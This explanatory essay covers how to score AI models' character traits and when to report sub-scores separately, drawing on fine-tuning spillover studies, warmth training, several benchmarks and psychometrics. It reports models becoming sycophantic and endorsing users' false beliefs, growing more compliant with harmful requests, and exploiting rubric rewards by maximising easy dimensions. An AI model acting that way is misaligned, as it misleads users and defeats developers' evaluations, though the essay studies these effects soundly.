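After each change, an LLM judge scored the altered model on all 24 traits from 0 to 100. *Spillover* is the change in a trait that the researchers weren't trying to change:

S(A→B) = score on B after raising A − score on B before.

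Before subtracting, the researchers converted each judge's score s to ln[q / (1 − q)], where q = (s + 0.5) / 101. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 98 counts nearly five times as much as one from 50 to 58. They then averaged the converted scores over the test questions and divided by each trait's standard deviation. On the resulting scale, other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the one the researchers were trying to change.

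Each trait in the battery has its own test questions, and so its own replies, which avoids a common source of halo. The researchers also removed questions whose sample answers differed on traits they weren't meant to measure. But one LLM, GPT-5.6-luna, did all the scoring, so any general bias it has toward a style of writing could still make scores on different traits correlate. On 1,200 replies, a second LLM's scores correlated at 0.92 with GPT-5.6-luna's, while people did only spot checks.

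For the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues kept the 19 traits that most resemble human personality traits. They treated each altered version of a model as if it were a person in a personality study, which gave them between 73 and 89 "people" per original model. Three factors accounted for about half the variation:

| Factor | Traits and their loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
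| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| 3 | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics did not load strongly on any factor. The three factors were very similar in all three models, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.92. Comparing factors across models is a better test of replication than repeating a questionnaire on the same models, although two of these three are the same model before and after post-training.

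Caring about the user loads mainly on the same factor as agreeableness, and on a different factor from honesty and sycophancy. That supports scoring care and honesty separately, much as social psychologists separate friendliness from morality. But the two could still be correlated. The researchers chose a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, but a trait can load on more than one factor. Caring about the user has a loading of 0.83 on factor 2, so its loading on factor 3 could be as high as √(1 − 0.83²) = 0.56.

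### Links that depend on the training

The factor analysis also leaves out *drift*, the researchers' term for changes that happen whatever trait they train for. They removed it by subtracting the average shift for each method before looking for factors. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for other traits lowered caring about the user by 0.99 on average, and even fine-tuning on examples meant to show no particular trait lowered it by 0.34. Fine-tuning seems to undo some of the model's post-training, since its drift across the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with the difference between it and the version without post-training. A developer who trains a model to write briefly might therefore find that it cares less about users, even if brevity is unrelated to coldness.

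Some direct effects of fine-tuning also differ from what one would expect from people. Fine-tuning on cooperation made the models less agreeable and less caring, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Fine-tuning on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56, although virtue ethics and spitefulness have opposite signs on factor 2. The factor analysis combined four methods and removed the average shift, so it can obscure the effect of one kind of training on one trait.

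Hunter and colleagues tested more generally whether human psychology predicts spillover. They matched each trait to its nearest human counterpart and had Claude Opus 5.5 supply the known correlations between those counterparts in people. The rank correlation between these and the spillover from fine-tuning was 0.32 overall, and 0.41 for the traits most strongly linked in people. Assuming that a trait always shifts by the same amount, whatever the training is for, predicted spillover better (0.58), and using spillover in the other two models worked better still (0.71). Errors in Claude's recall or in the matching could have lowered the correlations based on human data. Even so, an evaluator who assumes that traits vary together in a model as they do in people will often be wrong.

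Spillover can also run mostly in one direction. Raising trait A may change trait B even if raising B doesn't change A. The correlation between them can't show this because it is the same in both directions. The effect of B on A predicted the effect of A on B at only 0.18 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.56 after reinforcement learning, so how strongly two traits are linked depends partly on how a developer changes them.

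### Training models to be warm

Training a language model to be warmer can also make it less accurate. In an experiment published in *Nature* in April 2026, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to write warmer replies. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks such as answering factual questions and giving medical advice. They were also more sycophantic, agreeing more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness.

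Something about training for warmth seems to have caused the rise in errors. Models drift a lot under any training, so fine-tuning itself could have been the cause, but errors did not rise in the same way when the researchers trained some of the models to be colder instead.

Warmth and accuracy still mean different things, and it's easy to write a reply that has both. In the exam example, the model could say, "I'm so sorry. I can't promise that it will work out, but plenty of people pass on a later attempt, and you could ask the board where you lost marks." The link between the two traits may come from the training examples. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 warm replies, only 20 of which disagree with the user. The model could fit the other 980 by learning to be affectionate, to avoid disagreement, or both. Adding several hundred replies that kindly correct the user would help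 the model learn affection without learning to avoid disagreement. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

If training links two different qualities, scoring them separately can be essential, particularly when one improves at the other's expense. If a developer averaged warmth and accuracy into one score, that score could stay the same while the model became friendlier and less accurate.

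A comparison of finished models could easily miss this trade-off. In an invented example, three developers each train their model to be warmer:

| Model | Warmth before | Accuracy before | Warmth after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60% | 3 | 50% |
| B | 3 | 75% | 4 | 65% |
| C | 4 | 90% | 5 | 80% |

Each of the three models loses 10 points of accuracy when it is trained to be warmer. Warmth and accuracy still correlate perfectly across the models, both before and after the training, because the developer with the most accurate model also has the warmest one. The correlation across all six versions is 0.59. A buyer could correctly conclude that warmer models on this market tend to be more accurate, but a developer who added warmth for that reason would make the model less accurate.

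Warmth training made models more sycophantic, but in the factor analysis by Hunter and colleagues, sycophancy varied with narcissism and power-seeking rather than with caring about the user. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the training examples were different. Caring about users may include telling them things they don't want to hear, while a warm style may not. A warmer model's sycophancy could therefore depend on whether its training examples show care or a warm style.

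### What current scorecards can separate

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used an LLM judge to score ten models in simulated conversations with users. Each of the benchmark's 809 measures describes one observable behaviour as desirable or undesirable. On average, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm, but only 15.9 points apart on being helpful.

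A buyer has more to lose by ignoring the harm score, because models differ more on it. But the larger gap isn't evidence that the two scores vary separately. If three models scored 60, 68 and 76 for helping and 34, 53 and 72 for avoiding harm, the gaps between the highest and lowest scores would be 16 and 38 points, yet the scores would correlate perfectly.

Better evidence is that the ranking of models changed with the weights given to different measures. If one model beats another on every measure, no positive weights can reverse their order, so some measures must rank the models differently. Random error could cause some of these differences. The study used 48,540 conversations, or six per model for each measure if each conversation served a single measure. A model that shows a behaviour in three of six conversations could have a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Averages over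 many measures are much more precise, so the overall scores for helping and avoiding harm are safer to compare than scores for individual behaviours.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also checked the judge against experts, whose majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of the reviewed cases (kappa = 0.667). This agreement is good evidence that the judge can recognise the behaviours, but it doesn't indicate whether a model that shows one of them tends to show the others.

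### Five virtues from one ranking

In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) score nine families of models on practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. Their test, VirtueMap, has seven everyday dilemmas. In one, a colleague asks you not to mention a mistake in a spreadsheet after managers have praised the report. The five possible responses range from reporting the mistake immediately to leaving it in place, and the model ranks them from most to least ethically preferable.

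Each virtue has its own ideal order for the same five responses. A response gets 5 points for first place, 4 for second and so on, both in the model's ranking and in the ideal one. The two numbers for each response are multiplied together, and the products add up to a total A of between 35 and 55. The score for the virtue is

S = 100 × (A − 35) / 20.

If a model's ranking matches the ideal order for a virtue exactly, it scores 100 for that virtue. If the ideal order for another virtue differs only in swapping the top two responses, the same ranking scores 95 for that virtue. A model's overall score for each virtue is its average over the dilemmas.

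The researchers kept an ideal order only if more than 100 people had considered it and at least 95% had confirmed it. This is some evidence that the orders match what people mean by each virtue, although people may accept a proposed order more readily than they would come up with it themselves. Whether the virtues are separate is a different question, and the average scores published for the nine families allow a rough test of it. They give these correlations:

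| | Wisdom | Justice | Truthfulness | Courage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 0.03 | | | |
| Truthfulness | −0.54 | 0.69 | | |
| Courage | −0.57 | 0.74 | 0.97 | |
| Temperance | 0.90 | −0.19 | −0.76 | −0.78 |

Truthfulness and courage scores rise and fall almost together across the nine model families. Nine is a small sample, but the true correlation is probably above 0.85. Wisdom and temperance scores also track each other closely. The five virtue scores therefore seem to measure only two or three distinct traits in these models, mainly whether a model tends to speak up promptly or hold back.

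Models that score higher on practical wisdom score lower on truthfulness and courage, although Aristotle thought that practical wisdom brings the other virtues with it. The scoring method is a simpler explanation than a real conflict between these virtues. All five scores come from the same ranking, so two virtues with similar ideal orders must receive similar scores, whatever the model is like. For example, reporting the spreadsheet mistake at once is an obvious first choice for both truthfulness and courage. No ranking can match two different orders perfectly, so a model that gains on one virtue may have to lose on another. The correlations could change considerably with other dilemmas, such as one where the courageous choice is to keep a promise of secrecy.

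The differences between models are also uncertain. The gap between the highest and lowest family is widest for courage, at about 11 points, followed by temperance and justice at about 10 each. Each family completed the questionnaire only three to six times, and each family's largest margin of error is between 3.6 and 4.8 points either way. If two scores each have a margin of 4 points, the difference between them has a margin of about √(4² + 4²) = 5.7. Only about a third of the 36 pairs of families differ by more than that on courage. Five of the nine families have courage scores between 75.6 and 77.3, so their order means little.

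Those margins cover only the variation between a model's repeated answers to the same seven dilemmas. Different dilemmas would probably bring more variation. VirtueMap is also closer to a questionnaire than to a record of behaviour, because models choose the response they prefer. Contreras found that such answers can be very consistent without predicting what a model does. The results are best read as Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos suggest, as patterns of response to one questionnaire.

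### Sycophancy in real conversations

Developers can measure a model's character in real conversations. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026, quoted on Simon Willison's blog), Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in people's conversations with Claude. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

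An overall score would have hidden the difference between topics. If models vary this much by topic, the ranking of two models could also reverse when an evaluator switches from work problems to relationships.

The classifier gives a single verdict on four behaviours that can occur separately. Claude might praise a user's spiritual insights too freely but hold firm when the user disputes a fact, or do the reverse. A developer would probably fix these problems with different training examples. Recording the four behaviours separately for the conversations about spirituality and relationships would show whether they occur together often enough for one score to be enough.

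## Choosing between one score and several

Even if the scores for "acknowledges feelings" and "understands the specifics" both respond to the right edits, the evaluator still has to decide whether to publish two scores or one. Readers will treat any gap between the two as real, and a developer might retrain a chatbot to fix an apparent weakness that is only rating error.

### Whether a sub-score adds value

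Testing companies face a similar decision when candidates who fail an exam want to know which subject to study. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes a method that evaluators can use toچheck whether the observed sub-score or the total gives a better estimate of a reply's true sub-score, meaning its average over endless repeated ratings. If the total does, the observed sub-score adds no value. This can happen because the total contains more ratings, and when two dimensions are closely related, a rating of one is almost like a second rating of the other.

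The accuracy of each estimate is its squared correlation with the true sub-score. For the observed sub-score, that is simply its reliability. For the total of two sub-scores x and y, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r between them, it is

(reliability of x + r)² / [reliability of x × (2 + 2r)].

With the invented reliabilities from earlier (0.75 for feelings and 0.70 for specifics) and the correlation of 0.63, the total predicts the true feelings score with an accuracy of 1.38² / (0.75 × 3.26) = 0.78. The feelings score's own accuracy is 0.75, so the total is the better predictor. If the correlation were 0.30, the total's accuracy would be 1.05² / (0.75 × 2.60) = 0.57, and the feelings score would be worth having.

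| | Correlation of 0.63 | Correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| True feelings score, predicted from feelings | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| True feelings score, predicted from the total | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| True specifics score, predicted from specifics | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| True specifics score, predicted from the total | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Brennan (2011), in *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores*, reached the same rule by a different route and showed how much reliability a sub-score needs. If two dimensions have equal reliability and equal spread, and ρ is their correlation after correcting for random error, each adds value only if its reliability is at least 1 − (1 − ρ²) / (2ρ):

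| Corrected correlation | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the example, the corrected correlation is 0.87, so both scores would need a reliability of about 0.86. To reach that, the evaluator would have to average about 2.3 times as many independent ratings, for instance from seven raters instead of three.

With more than two dimensions, an evaluator can use a shortcut from *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014). It estimates the ratio of the two accuracies as 1.15 + 0.51 × (the sub-score's reliability) − 0.67 × (its corrected correlation with the sum of the other dimensions). A ratio above 1 means the sub-score adds value. For feelings at a correlation of 0.63, the estimate is 0.95. The equation comes from simulated exams, so an evaluator should do the full calculation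 when the result is close to 1.

Many published sub-scores add no value. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a survey of 25 tests, 16 of which had no sub-score that added value. In simulations, sub-scores needed about 20 questions each and a corrected correlation below about 0.85 to add value. Published sub-scores fall short partly because testing companies often split up a test built to measure a single skill. Experts divided one test of computer and information skills into seven areas, but the answers showed only one factor, so the company reports one score. Questionnaires built around narrow traits do better. One personality inventory had an average reliability of 0.75 with only eight questions per trait.

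Whether a separate score adds value also depends on what the total includes. Brennan reworked Haberman's figures for the American SAT admissions test and found that the verbal score added value to a total of verbal and mathematics. Within the verbal section, the scores for reading, analogies and sentence completion added nothing to the verbal total. An evaluator of chatbots might find that empathy and honesty deserve separate scores but the parts of empathy don't.

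A narrow pass or fail means little in a small sample. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method does not account for sampling variability. With 100 independent replies, the true correlation behind an observed 0.63 could plausibly be from 0.49 to 0.74. The total's accuracy for feelings would then be between 0.69 and 0.85, a range that includes the 0.75 it has to beat. Even with 500 replies, the accuracy range would be 0.74 to 0.81, which still includes 0.75.

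### Whether a gap between two scores is real

Someone who reads a profile mostly looks at the gaps, and a gap contains the errors of both scores. For two scores with equal spread, *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the usual formula:

reliability of the difference = (reliability of x + reliability of y − 2r) / (2 − 2r).

If the feelings and specifics scores correlate at 0.63, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.19 / 0.74 = 0.26. If they correlate at 0.30, the reliability is 0.85 / 1.40 = 0.61. When a reply scores one standard deviation higher on feelings than on specifics, the best estimate of the true gap at a reliability of 0.26 is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the reply's true score is higher on specifics is about one in four at a reliability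 of 0.26 and about one in seven at 0.61.

Sinharay and colleagues used real exam answers to demonstrate the problem. They divided a long exam into three short versions, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On the first version, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, but only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science on the second version. Of the 373 candidates with the opposite pattern, 49% scored higher in science again, partly because the science questions were harder.

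Sub-scores can pass Haberman's test and still give an unreliable profile. When the two exam dimensions have a correlation of 0.50, both pass, but the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.45. In *The Use of Multivariate Generalizability Theory to Evaluate the Quality of Subscores*, Jiang and Raymond (2018) used an index of whole-profile reliability and found many such cases in simulations. For two dimensions with the same average and spread, their index equals the reliability of the difference.

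A low value doesn't necessarily mean the ratings are poor. As *Beyond classical metrics* explains, even an excellent measure will give unreliable differences if the true differences hardly vary. In that case, using one score instead of several loses very little information.

Gaps between average scores can be much more reliable than gaps between scores for a single reply. If a chatbot's average over 100 independent replies is half a standard deviation lower on specifics than on feelings, that gap is almost six times its standard error. Tests that rely on correlations can miss this pattern, as Jiang and Raymond point out, because lowering the specifics score by the same amount in every reply doesn't change the correlation. The gap could also arise because the rubric makes high scores harder to get for specifics, so the evaluator should compare it with other chatbots' gaps.

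### What the formulas assume

The calculations above assume both scores have the same spread. If scores for specifics vary twice as much as scores for feelings and the evaluator adds them without standardising, specifics dominates the total. The total then predicts the true feelings score at only 0.72, so feelings now passes. The reliability of the difference rises from 0.26 to 0.42, but the difference now correlates at 0.87 with the specifics score and mostly repeats it.

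They also assume that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, but halo makes them correlated. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.63 when the same person gives both and at 0.50 when different people do, and that the reliabilities come from agreement between raters. With separate raters, the total predicts the true feelings score at 0.69, below 0.75. An evaluator who used one rater for both scores would have rejected a worthwhile split because of halo.

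Halo that raises both scores equally cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1996) shows that the usual formula therefore underestimates the reliability of the difference when errors are positively correlated. In this example, the reliability of one person's differences would be (1.45 − 2 × 0.50) / (2 − 2 × 0.63) = 0.61 rather than 0.26. But halo doesn't always raise both scores equally. If a rater gives an affectionate but mistaken reply top marks for everything, no formula can recover the mistake from those ratings.

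Rerunning a single judge to measure its reliability won't reveal the problem. Lee and Harris (2025) note in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that reliability estimates rarely reflect systematic influences such as rater bias.

### Borrowing from the other dimensions

An evaluator can make an unreliable sub-score more accurate by combining it with the total. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of an imaginary candidate who scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. Her estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from both. Combined estimates are often more accurate than those from either score alone, and Sinharay and colleagues recommend considering them.

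Borrowing has a serious drawback for ratings of a virtue, because a reply can earn credit for understanding by being affectionate, which a careful rater tries to prevent. At a correlation of 0.63, the best estimate of specifics is 0.50 times the specifics score plus 0.31 times the feelings score, with both in standard deviations from the average. If a reply is one standard deviation above average on feelings and half a standard deviation below on specifics, its estimated score for specifics is 0.06, slightly above average.

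The same objection applies to relying on the total alone. Because warm replies usually show understanding, a total may predict understanding well across all replies but predict it poorly for the warm, mistaken replies that a developer most needs to find. Brennan accepts that a sufficiently reliable sub-score may be worth reporting even when the total better predicts the quality it measures, because the total also contains unrelated information.

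### Average, weighted sum or minimum

An evaluator who wants a single result has to choose how to combine the dimensions. Suppose the user in the exam example has not told their spouse because the spouse is in surgery, and can't wait to talk to them. Two chatbots reply:

- **Reply C:** "I'm so sorry, my dear, that must hurt. It's hard to be so afraid of your spouse's reaction. What do you think they would say?"
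- **Reply D:** "That sounds disappointing. You failed again, and your spouse is in surgery. Would you like to talk about it?"

Reply C scores 2 for feelings because it is tender and 2 for inviting more because it asks a particular question, but 0 for specifics because it contradicts the message. Reply D is plain but accurate, and scores 1 on all three.

| Rule | Reply C | Reply D | Better reply |
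|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | C |
| Weighted sum (20% feelings, 60% specifics, 20% inviting more) | 0.80 | 1.00 | D |
| At least 1 on every dimension | Fails | Passes | D |

Averaging the three scores lets affection make up for misunderstanding. Reply C loses a point for misreading the user but gains one for feelings, and its question then puts it ahead. Averaging would be reasonable if all three scores measured the same trait, because each could then help correct errors in the others, but it makes little sense if empathy requires understanding.

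A weighted sum gives the right answer here, but someone has to defend the weights, and high scores on other dimensions can still offset a failure on one. The weights may also have less effect than they seem to. If every reply scores 2 for feelings, doubling the weight on feelings doesn't change the ranking.

Requiring a minimum score on each dimension prevents any such trade, but as with the Berlin wisdom criteria, a single rating error can fail a good reply. A minimum also doesn't distinguish adequate replies from excellent ones. A good compromise for this rubric is to fail any reply that contradicts the user's message and average each remaining reply's scores. Raters then have to be especially accurate only about whether a reply contradicts the message.

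### One judgement or several

Instead of combining scores, an evaluator can ask for one overall rating, or show a rater two replies and ask which is more empathic. One advantage of comparing replies is that a strict judge is usually strict with both. Overall judgements can also reflect faults that the rubric's author did not foresee, such as a question that is specific but cruel. There is some evidence that LLMs can make such judgements. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. But LLM judges tended to favour answers in a particular position, so an evaluator should show them each pair in both orders.

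Comparing two replies doesn't show whether either is good, since the better of two cruel replies still wins. Comparisons can also form a cycle when a virtue has several parts. Suppose three replies score (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) on three dimensions, and a judge prefers whichever reply is better on more of them. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Comparisons don't always take fewer judgements, either. If five chatbots answer the same 100 messages, comparing every pair in both orders takes 2,000 judgements, while scoring each reply on three dimensions takes 1,500.

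Separate scores are more useful when the dimensions give raters different things to look at. Sheppard (2019), in *Checking Your Analytic Performance Rubrics for a Halo Effect*, examined 122 rubrics she had completed while teaching English to international students. She had scored each student's leadership of a class discussion on introduction, comprehensibility, inclusion of others, interaction and timing. Correlations between these scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.34. In her earlier research on students' speech, where raters judged qualities such as pronunciation, grammar and fluency, correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.96. Sheppard did not measure the reliability of her scores, so random error may explain some of the low correlations. But a teacher can plausibly judge timing separately from the introduction more easily than fluency from pronunciation. Sheppard warns that if the scores don't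 distinguish the dimensions, scoring them separately wastes the teacher's time and may misinform students.

LLM judges can fill in a detailed rubric quickly, which makes it easy to collect more scores than the judgements can support. On one set of chatbot replies with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a constant guess matched the human score 60.0% of the time, while the three main LLM judges matched it between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time. The judges were still more useful for ranking replies, which a constant guess can't do. But one judge's sub-score for a single reply is weak evidence of the score a person would have given.

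An evaluator can combine the two methods, using overall comparisons to find out which chatbot people prefer and separate scores to investigate why. If the preferred chatbot scores lower on every dimension, the rubric probably leaves out something those people care about.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards when training models. Chen and colleagues say this allows reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. They cite evidence that rewards from checklists of separate items consistently outperform reward models that give a single number. That evidence is about instruction following, where one item might be that the answer has three paragraphs. Items about understanding another person are much harder to check.

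If the reward is an average, a one-point gain on any dimension raises it by the same amount, so the model may learn the easiest dimension first. Suppose a round of training could raise the score for feelings by 0.5 or the score for specifics by 0.1. With three dimensions, the gain in feelings would raise the average by 0.17, and the gain in specifics would raise it by 0.03. Many training methods sample several replies to the same message and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the replies score 0 for specifics and only their affection varies, the model learns nothing about understanding from that message, whatever weight the developer gave specifics.

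This may be why Zhan and colleagues' smaller model improved much more at encouraging elaboration than at demonstrating understanding. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Gupta and colleagues showing that it is hard to approximate complex reward functions with fixed rubrics. A developer may therefore need to revise the rubric as the model starts to produce replies that score better than they should.

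Rewarding only replies that pass a minimum on every dimension would stop the model from neglecting the hard ones, but it can make learning very slow. If half of a model's early replies pass on feelings, half on inviting more and a tenth on specifics, and the passes are independent, only one reply in 40 gets a reward. Averaging the scores but giving no reward to replies that contradict the user's message, such as Reply C, would avoid most of this problem, because accurate but plain replies would still get some reward.

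A second LLM judge is a weak safeguard against a model that has learned to exploit the first. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of Jev, an AI judge that returns only probabilities. LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, when independent errors would have matched it 50.3% of the time. A developer should therefore have people rate some replies throughout training, and leave a few dimensions out of the reward to see whether replies get worse on them.

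Training can also break the correlation between dimensions, as when training models for warmth made them less accurate. The result of Haberman's test applies only to the replies in the sample, so a developer who merges two scores because they correlate closely should keep recording both and repeat the test after each major round of training.

### What to report

The evaluator can decide about each dimension in turn, using ratings from separate raters where possible:

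| Decision | When to choose it | In the exam example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | The score responds to the wrong edits, or raters still disagree after the evaluator has revised the question and averaged more ratings | "Understands the specifics", if it still rises with length after several revisions |
| Merge | The total predicts the true sub-score better than the sub-score does, and nobody would act differently on seeing two scores | "Tenderness" and "acknowledges feelings" |
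| Keep for diagnosis only | The score responds to the right edits, but it adds no value in single replies or the gaps are too unreliable to publish | "Understands the specifics", at a correlation of 0.63 with feelings: publish the total, but track each chatbot's average for specifics |
| Report separately | The score adds value, the gaps are reliable enough for the decision at hand, and readers would act on them | "Understands the specifics", at a correlation of 0.30 with feelings, with a warning not to read much into small gaps in single replies |
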